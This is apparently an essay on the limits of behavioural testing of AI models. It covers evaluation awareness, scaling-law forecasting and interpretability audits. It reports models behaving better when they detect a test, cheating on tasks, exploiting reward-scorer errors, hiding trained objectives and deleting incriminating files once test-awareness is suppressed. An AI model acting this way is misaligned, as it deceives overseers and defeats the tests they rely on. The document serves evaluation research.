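In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These figures depend on the method of measurement. A set of questions that brings out the ability in one model can do much worse with another, and Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores on the real-use transcripts came from which model had written the transcript.

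Williams and colleagues report an even larger difference. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, which is a strong argument for testing with replayed conversations.

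Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it will behave in use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, and the tester doesn't know which 100 tests to count.

Models don't always mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so anyone counting only those mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. Anthropic's June 2026 system card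 for Mythos 5 also describes the rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. The clearest example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by peralice, a writer on the forum LessWrong. In this experiment, peralice gave models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with or without an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the two conditions differed only in that line, so there is little doubt that it caused the drop.

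Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 support this. Using readings of the model's internal states, its researchers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because awareness could make behaviour worse as well as better. For example, a model might take a harmful action because it thinks the situation isn't real.

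Other results suggest a smaller effect. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and blatant hazards may have been easier both to refuse and to recognise as tests. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested make little difference to what it does. That study used open-weight models, so it may not apply to Fable 5.2.

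My reading is hard to state simply because the studies cover different models, and the effect of test awareness probably differs a lot from one model to another. Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did report results for GPT-6 Astra. But according to the publication Transformer, it said that because the model was aware of tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. OpenAI itself says that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

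### Long runs and many agents

It is easy to overestimate how many tests one has run on an agent. Suppose a tester sees no failures in 100 tasks of 1,000 steps each. The steps within a task depend on one another, so the rule of three applies to the 100 tasks, not the 100,000 steps, and implies that the agent fails in at most about 3% of tasks. Small risks also add up over a long run. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 10% of 1,000-step tasks will include a failure.

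Realistic test conditions are also hard to create. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues write that reconstructing all of this exactly may be infeasible, but that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

To address this, they had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model was then given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of this extra information, the third model picked the simulated continuation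 as real 11.6% of the time. When it had all of it, the third model did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can be informative even if neither rate matches real use, because the same flaws in the simulation affect both models. It can still mislead if the newer model is better at recognising simulations. Agent tests have also turned up unwelcome surprises. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low" because it became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, as its August 2026 risk report discussed.

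When many agents work together, each one's messages become part of the others' external conditions. A tester who runs agents one at a time never samples those conditions. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs, and what passes between one pair can affect the rest. Copies of the same model are also likely to share weaknesses, so one message may mislead many of them. If a thousand agents read the same message and make the same mistake, that counts as one failure of the group, and a run of the whole group counts as one trial. Testers may not know which agents can influence one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

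### A dilemma about regularities

If a model's behaviour on one input had no connection with its behaviour on any other, passing a test would give no evidence about any other particular input. Testers could still use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, as with the multiplication table, but only for uses drawn from the same source as the tests. The sample would not help with a new kind of request, and would help little with a failure that happens once in a billion uses.

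In a footnote, Worden considers whether passed tests could build up confidence that such a program is right about everything. By Bayes' theorem, each success raises the probability that it is, but the starting probability might be so small that no finite number of successes would bring it near 1. This objection surely holds for a table of unrelated entries.

Real models often respond to similar inputs in similar ways. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison will usually refuse again if someone adds a comma to the request. Testers rely on regularities of this sort whenever they draw conclusions about inputs unlike the ones they sampled. But a model's behaviour follows from its weights, its inputs and chance, so something in the weights must help to produce the regularity. Analysis might be able to find out what it is and how far the regularity extends. In Worden's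 example from engineering, a steam locomotive stays on its rails, apart from rare accidents, so its designers don't need to test what it would do in a field or on a beach. They also know that it stays there because its wheels have flanges.

Barez and colleagues make a similar point about networks. Whether good test results carry over to real use depends on the mechanism that produced them, and tests can't identify the mechanism. Two models might give the same answers to every test question, one by a method that works generally and the other by a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

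Tests show little about how a model will behave outside the conditions they sampled unless its behaviour is regular. If it is regular enough for the results to generalise, that regularity has a cause that analysis may be able to find, so testing may not be the only way to know what the model will do.

The best reply is that people can know about a regularity without knowing its cause. Bedau watched many runs of 3-3 Life and inferred a law that its patterns never grow forever. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The OpenAI team forecast a new model's behaviour from its replies to old conversations, without needing to know why the behaviour and the replies were similar. A defender of testing can add that even if a cause exists, it may be of no use to us. "The model refuses to help with poisons" is easy to state, but the cause might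 involve billions of weights and have no simpler description. We might then be able to trace it only by running the model.

I find this a good reply to the second half of the dilemma, because it shows that a regularity can support predictions even if analysis never explains it. But a record of past runs doesn't show where a regularity stops. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot succeed if the model's results on those are a poor guide to its results on rare ones. A model that recognises tests might behave regularly in every test but differently everywhere else. Testers can make their tests more varied and realistic, and check their forecasts after release, but they have to guess which differences matter. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested address one of those differences more directly.

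The reply also supports a weaker claim than the original, namely that some regularities may have causes that nobody can trace except by running the model. To show that testing is the only route, one would have to establish this for every regularity that matters. Successful tests can't do that, because they would come out the same whether or not the causes could be found without running the model.

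## Forecasting a model from smaller models

Developers can forecast some things about a model before they train it. They train a series of much smaller models, measure each one, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. If such forecasts are accurate, testing a model's behaviour is not the only way to know something about it.

### Scaling laws

Developers forecast loss better than any other quantity. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss for a whole text is the average over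 all its tokens, also called log-perplexity.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models, more data and more computation. According to Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, it follows a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. If C is the number of operations used in training, one common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose A, b and E to fit the small models. Some versions of the law leave E out, and the line is exactly straight only in those versions. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−b).

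Here is a made-up example. Three small models, trained with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 operations, have losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each loss is 0.9 times the one before, so a law with no floor fits perfectly. Four more tenfold steps give 3.24 × 0.9^4 = 2.13 at 10^24 operations. But a law with a floor of 1.7, where the rest of the loss shrinks by a factor of 0.82 at each step, fits almost as well:

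| Training operations | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10^19 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| 10^20 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| 10^24 | 2.13 | 2.40 |

The two laws differ by about 0.01 for the small models, which could easily be noise, and by 0.27 for the large one.

Real forecasts have the same problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, reports that researchers usually fit these laws to models that span only a few orders of magnitude. Their conclusions can depend on which equation they fit, how they train the models and even how they count parameters. Most of the surveyed papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

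The best-known disagreement was about how large a model to train with a given amount of computation, C. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it grows as C^0.50. With 100 times as much computation, the best model would have about 29 times as many parameters under the first law and ten times as many under the second. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the difference to how the 2020 study counted parameters and to the small size of its models. Hoffmann's group had trained over 400 models, but in *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found problems with one of the group's estimates and produced another that fitted the data better.

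A scaling law also applies only to a particular way of building models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some improvements barely show up in small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who tested it only on small models would probably underestimate it.

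Scaling laws are macro-level laws in Bedau's sense, because researchers discover them by observing many models rather than by deriving a model's loss from its micro facts. A scaling-law forecast also starts from the training set-up, so its success or failure doesn't settle whether the model's behaviour can be predicted from its finished weights without running it.

### From loss to performance on a task

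Users want to know whether a model can fix a bug or translate a contract, and loss doesn't directly measure this. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion with the OpenAI team that built that model, quotes a remark that lower loss means greater intelligence in "all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The team could predict the loss in advance, but evidently had no comparable formula for the model's abilities.

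Forecasters therefore need another curve, one that relates loss or some other general measure to performance on the task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting how well agents will do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Some predict the benchmark score directly from computation or release date. Others first forecast a general measure of ability, such as a summary of many benchmark scores or a rating based on human judgements, and then use it to forecast the score. Pimpale and colleagues backtest the methods, fitting them to older models and comparing the forecasts with newer models' known results.

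This requires some earlier models to have had at least a little success. If every small model scores zero, there is nothing to extend.

### Emergent abilities and weak emergence

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described many cases that seemed to be like this. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that one can't predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In an example from Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

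Wei's definition of emergence differs from Bedau's weak emergence because it compares different models, while Bedau's is about what one can derive within a single system. An ability such as addition could appear suddenly in the largest model, and so be emergent in Wei's sense, but still have a short cut that predicts the result without running the model. Conversely, models' writing could improve smoothly with size, while running the model could still be the only way to find out the exact wording of a long reply. So how suddenly an ability appears is not evidence for or against premise 2. Sudden jumps matter here because, if they were unpredictable, they would prevent people from forecasting a model's abilities from smaller models.

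In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token, p | Accuracy for the whole answer, p^10 |
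|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would think the ability came from almost nowhere, though the model had been improving steadily.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate accuracy per digit from the addition scores. If each sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is more than 13 times the size of the second, so it is fairer to compare gains per doubling in size. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling between the first two models, then by about 19 between the second and third. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling, then by 11, so there is no late jump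 on this measure. The calculation is crude, because carrying links the digits of a sum, but it shows how much the choice of metric can matter.

The reply makes the jumps less mysterious, but it doesn't make long tasks easy to forecast. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a success rate of 97% per step gives 5% for the whole task, and 99% per step gives 37%. An error of two percentage points would normally be excellent for a single-step forecast, but here it makes the forecast of little use for the whole task.

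Krakauer and colleagues report that later studies have questioned how generally the smooth account holds. They also mention a different explanation, that larger models are better at using examples in the prompt and benefit more from training to follow instructions. Havlík thinks the debate over metrics misses what makes networks emergent. He is right that the shape of the curve doesn't settle whether anyone can derive a network's behaviour from its neurons. But forecasting a model from smaller ones does depend on that shape.

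### Loss and ability in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

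These differences look tiny, since a loss of 0.91 means the model gives the right token a probability of 40% on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from those two numbers that the second model would do original mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. OpenAI has at least forecast what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70, though "transformative" is too vague to test well.

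The losses also departed from their earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, a developer that had reached a loss of 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 would not have reached 0.76 until about 2030.

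Even a perfect forecast of loss would miss a large part of what determines ability. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the second stage. (This is the same Kaplan as in the 2020 study, now Anthropic's chief science officer.) oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures that Anthropic used to make the point, which include scores on its own index of general ability:

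| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so ranking them by loss would put it first, but its score was the third highest.

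In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of this effect for models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ability rose over time about 52% as fast as it did for the best models of this kind (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

One can also forecast without using loss, by extending the trend in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Extending that line from o3, which scored 147 in April 2025, gives about 169 for November 2026. Epoch AI reported that month that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and beaten the earlier trend. By this rough calculation, the model reached its score about four months ahead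 of the trend. That still seems to me a fairly good forecast over a year and a half.

### What a broken trend shows

The sudden fall in OpenAI's losses doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law failed. A scaling law relates loss to computation for one way of building models. Cotra and Denain's trend relates loss to the date, so it also depends on how much computation OpenAI used and when its research projects succeeded. Raschka writes that he would love to see the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, outsiders can't tell whether the new models departed from the old curve or followed it with more computation.

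In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) combines the second sort of explanation with better methods. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up several times in quick succession. This fits with Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. The slow period would then be as unusual as the fast one. Mowshowitz doubts Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data and that the newer models split text into tokens differently.

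Trends in ability are also complicated. Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the two main accelerations happened at different companies, with OpenAI's models starting to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A graph of only the best model at each date hides this. Whether a trend shows an acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found one around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but not on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

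These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the mechanism behind the trends. Someone who has followed a glider gun through one cycle knows why it keeps firing and that an object in its way could stop it. Theorists have several explanations for the power law in loss but don't agree on one, and an annual trend at one company also depends on its budget and luck. People can use such a law successfully for years without being able to list the conditions it depends on, so they may discover a condition only when it changes and the forecast fails. I would trust an extrapolation much less after a major change in how developers train models, such as the arrival of reasoning models, even if the trend line had fitted the data perfectly until then.

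### Average ability and particular behaviours

At their best, these forecasts give knowledge about a model that nobody has run. A company can estimate a planned model's loss and, less reliably, its general ability, early enough to decide which safety tests to prepare. A defender of behavioural testing could rightly reply that all this knowledge comes from testing other models, but the argument from weak emergence was supposed to show that one has to run the model in question.

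The forecasts are much less useful for predicting particular behaviours, because a behaviour that involves few tokens barely changes the average loss. Suppose one token in a million in the test text comes at a point where a model might insert a vulnerability, and a change in training raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which wouldn't show in a figure given to two or three decimal places. Two models could therefore have the same reported loss even if only one of them sabotages code.

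Forecasters can instead measure one behaviour, such as flattery, in a series of models and extend the trend. For GPT-5.4, even assuming no change from the previous model did as well on average as replaying conversations. But developers deliberately change such behaviours between releases, and a trend in earlier models doesn't reflect a later decision to penalise flattery more heavily.

A behaviour may also depend on an ability that earlier models lacked or made little use of. In peralice's cheating experiment, telling Claude Fable 5.1 that its task was part of a benchmark made little difference to its cheating. Anyone forecasting from that result would have missed the large drop in cheating when Fable 5.2 was told the same thing.

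## What can be learned from inside a running model

Even if one can find out what a model does with an input only by running it, one need not judge the run by its outputs alone. Premise 3 equates simulating a model with testing its behaviour, but a simulation in Bedau's sense computes the state of every part at every step, while behavioural evaluation uses only the text or actions that come out.

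Someone watching the R pentomino would have to look at the cells themselves, not just the number of living cells, to rule out a later collision that would restart the growth.

A defender of premise 3 could widen "behavioural evaluation" to cover everything observable during a run. The premise would then be true, but the argument would show only that somebody has to run the model. It would give no reason to think that prompts and replies are enough.

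### Same outputs by different routes

Here are two made-up networks that are supposed to double a number, x. Their hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- Network A has one hidden unit, ReLU(x). Its output is twice that unit.
- Network B has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(10 − x). Its output is the first minus the second, plus 10.

| Input | A's hidden unit | A's output | B's hidden units | B's output |
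|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 and 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 and 1 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 and 0 | 22 |

A tester who tries every whole number from 0 to 10 will find no errors in either network. If the tester also records the activations, they will see that B has a second unit, which falls as x rises and reaches zero at 10. This is a reason to look more closely, but B's output might not depend on that unit, since "twice the first unit" fits all eleven results equally well.

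To test whether B depends on the second unit, the tester intervenes by running B on 4 again with that unit forced from 6 to 0. The output rises from 8 to 14, so B does depend on it. For any x above 10, the unit will be zero and the output will rise by only one for each increase of one in x. The tester can now predict, without running B on 12, that the output for that input will be 22.

Sometimes outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks of noisy units, one with a loop and one a simple chain. At the moment the answer comes out, both networks give each answer with exactly the same probability, so no number of tests at that moment can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about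 four trials.

If two networks gave the same outputs on every possible input, someone who only wanted to know what they would do could ignore any difference in mechanism. The mechanism matters to that person when the outputs differ on untested inputs, as they do for A and B. A test at 12 would have exposed B, but the eleven results gave the tester no hint that anything changed at 10, and a hint helps when there are 10^5,000 possible prompts to choose from.

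### Four ways of looking inside

*Probes* are the simplest method. Researchers run a model on two kinds of input, such as tests and ordinary requests, and record its activations at one layer. They then fit a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and check it on held-out inputs. To use less computation, they can instead subtract the average activations for one kind from the average for the other, which gives a direction to measure new inputs against.

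According to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), asking a model whether it is being tested itself suggests a test, and the model's answer may not match the computation behind its behaviour. A probe avoids these problems by examining the model's activations instead. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. The probe may also detect the wrong thing, such as multiple-choice format if all the tests are multiple-choice and none of the ordinary requests are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that prompt format can confound probes in this way.

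*Sparse features* are meant to show what a model represents when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of recorded activations. It learns a long list of directions, d_1, d_2 and so on, and rewrites each list of activations, h, as

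h ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

where nearly all the strengths f_i are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A newer technique goes further and trains a language model to describe activations in words. Anthropic calls such a model an activation verbaliser.

*Circuit tracing* looks for the components that produce a particular output. Barez and colleagues explain one method with an invented model that reveals an administrator's password if the prompt begins with a secret trigger. Researchers first run the model on the triggering prompt and save the activations. They then add noise to the input so that the model no longer outputs the password, and repeat this noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations of a single component. If restoring a component brings the password back, that component helps produce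 it. By repeating this for the connections between components, researchers can draw a graph of the route from input to output.

*Interventions* change a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it's "probably just stress" when the patient objects. To correct this, researchers can write pairs of statements, in which one statement keeps to an assessment under pressure and the other gives way. They record the activations at the end of each statement, subtract the second from the first in each pair, and average the differences. They then add this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it writes. Subtracting the vector instead should make the model more compliant.

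All four methods need runs, though not the same kind:

| Method | Runs it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | recorded runs on labelled inputs, then one forward pass for each new input | the activations contain certain information |
| Sparse features | a very large number of recorded runs, then one forward pass for each new input | a learned pattern is active |
| Circuit tracing | many altered runs for each prompt | certain components carry a particular output |
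| Intervention | ordinary and altered runs on the same inputs | the behaviour depends on the activations that were changed |

None of these methods undermines premise 2, unlike deductions from the weights that need no runs. Probes come closest to undermining it, because they sometimes need only one forward pass.

An altered run shows what the model would have done if one thing inside it had been different. Bedau asked the same kind of question when he imagined destroying a glider gun's first six gliders. An altered run is not a simulation of the model in his sense, because someone breaks the model's own rule partway through.

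### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known errors in the automated scorer that rewards models during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model, and three of them found it.

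This experiment does not show how much access to the weights and activations contributed to success. The three successful teams had that access and the fourth could only query the model, but the fourth team also lacked the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of those data. There was also only one team without access to internals. If exactly one of four equally placed teams had failed through bad luck, there would have been a one in four chance that it was that team.

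Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, using AI investigators instead of human teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or passing off code that hard-coded the expected test answers as a real solution. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

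With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box ones:

- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. Success rose to 58.0%.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Success rose to 53.2%.
- With prefilling, the investigator fixes the first words of the reply and the model has to carry on from them. Success rose to 51.6%.

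These tools worked well only when another model generated a varied set of prompts for them; otherwise, they were no better than chat.

White-box tools helped less, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the investigator's success rate by about four percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

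There were exceptions. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 run of 16. When it could also see sparse features, several of which concerned AI governance, it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs of 16. With prefilling, it found the behaviour in 15. For the model that faked its solutions, features pointed directly to a relevant topic, the formats of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

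This is the best evidence here that behavioural testing can outperform methods that use a model's internals, and it is a reason to be cautious about claims that evaluators will find hidden behaviour simply by looking inside. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might make better use of noisy internal evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so behaviour that arose naturally might be harder to detect this way.

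Even so, the result doesn't support premise 3. In the regulation case, the investigator could see the outputs whether or not it had the features, and it did much better when it had them. The activations therefore gave it information it hadn't got from the outputs, although it still used ordinary prompts to confirm what it inferred from the features.

### Changing a model's representation of being tested

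Examining a model's internals is most useful when its test results are hard to trust. For example, if a model might be behaving well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, researchers can try to suppress that recognition and see whether the model still behaves well.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early experiment of this sort from 2025. The researchers gave the model 100 invented situations that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. In over 80% of them, the model remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. The researchers then looked in the model's activations for directions that seemed to represent being tested, and suppressed them one at a time. They found some of these directions from sparse features and others by subtracting the activations for contrasting statements.

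Suppressing each of the directions the researchers tested made the model mention tests less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 situations out of 100. When the researchers altered ten random features by the same amount as a control, the model never misbehaved, so not every disturbance of this size makes it act badly.

In one situation, a company's AI assistant could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. Normally the model emphatically refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers pushed its activations away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the original refusal. Nobody could have learned this from the reply. But the altered model also deleted the files without any of its usual reasoning, so the change may have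 partly impaired its thinking.

The effect varied a lot. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and on a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of several directions, and picking the maximum tends to exaggerate an effect. It was also below the 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 with unaltered activations. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, which seems right for these scenarios.

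Anthropic also examined whether the representation matters in ordinary runs, when nobody interferes with it, by sampling ten replies to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the strength of four features weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. The features explained only a small part of the variation between runs, so the rest could have many other causes.

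Anthropic used an activation verbaliser on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to look for signs that it recognised tests without saying so. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work at the company, the figure was roughly 0.3%. In one audit, the model was given the role of a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and asked to buy enriched uranium. It refused on the grounds that nuclear proliferation is dangerous, while the verbaliser's output described the situation as a safety evaluation.

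The researchers also suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched in an early version of Mythos Preview. Their controls included a contrast between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. It had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely separate tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

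Suppressing a direction in these experiments shows what happens when that direction is weaker, while the figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 rests on an interpretation of what happened in a run. It is the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. As cheema explains, an investigator examines the internal readings, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the readings connect the awareness to something the model did.

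Altering activations isn't always the best way to do this, however. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to write a certain marker when it recognises a test. Adding a line to the prompt to say that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and worked better than steering vectors. Anyone who can write prompts can add such a line, but a model that is good at recognising tests may not believe it. Telling this model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect.

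### What it costs to establish a claim about mechanism

Researchers usually support a claim about a mechanism by trying it on a batch of prompts. He, Wu and their colleagues asked how many trials such a claim needs. They want a procedure that wrongly confirms a claim with probability at most α, whatever the network is really like, and they call this a certificate. They prove that a certificate sure to confirm a true claim needs an average number of trials, N, of at least

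N ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

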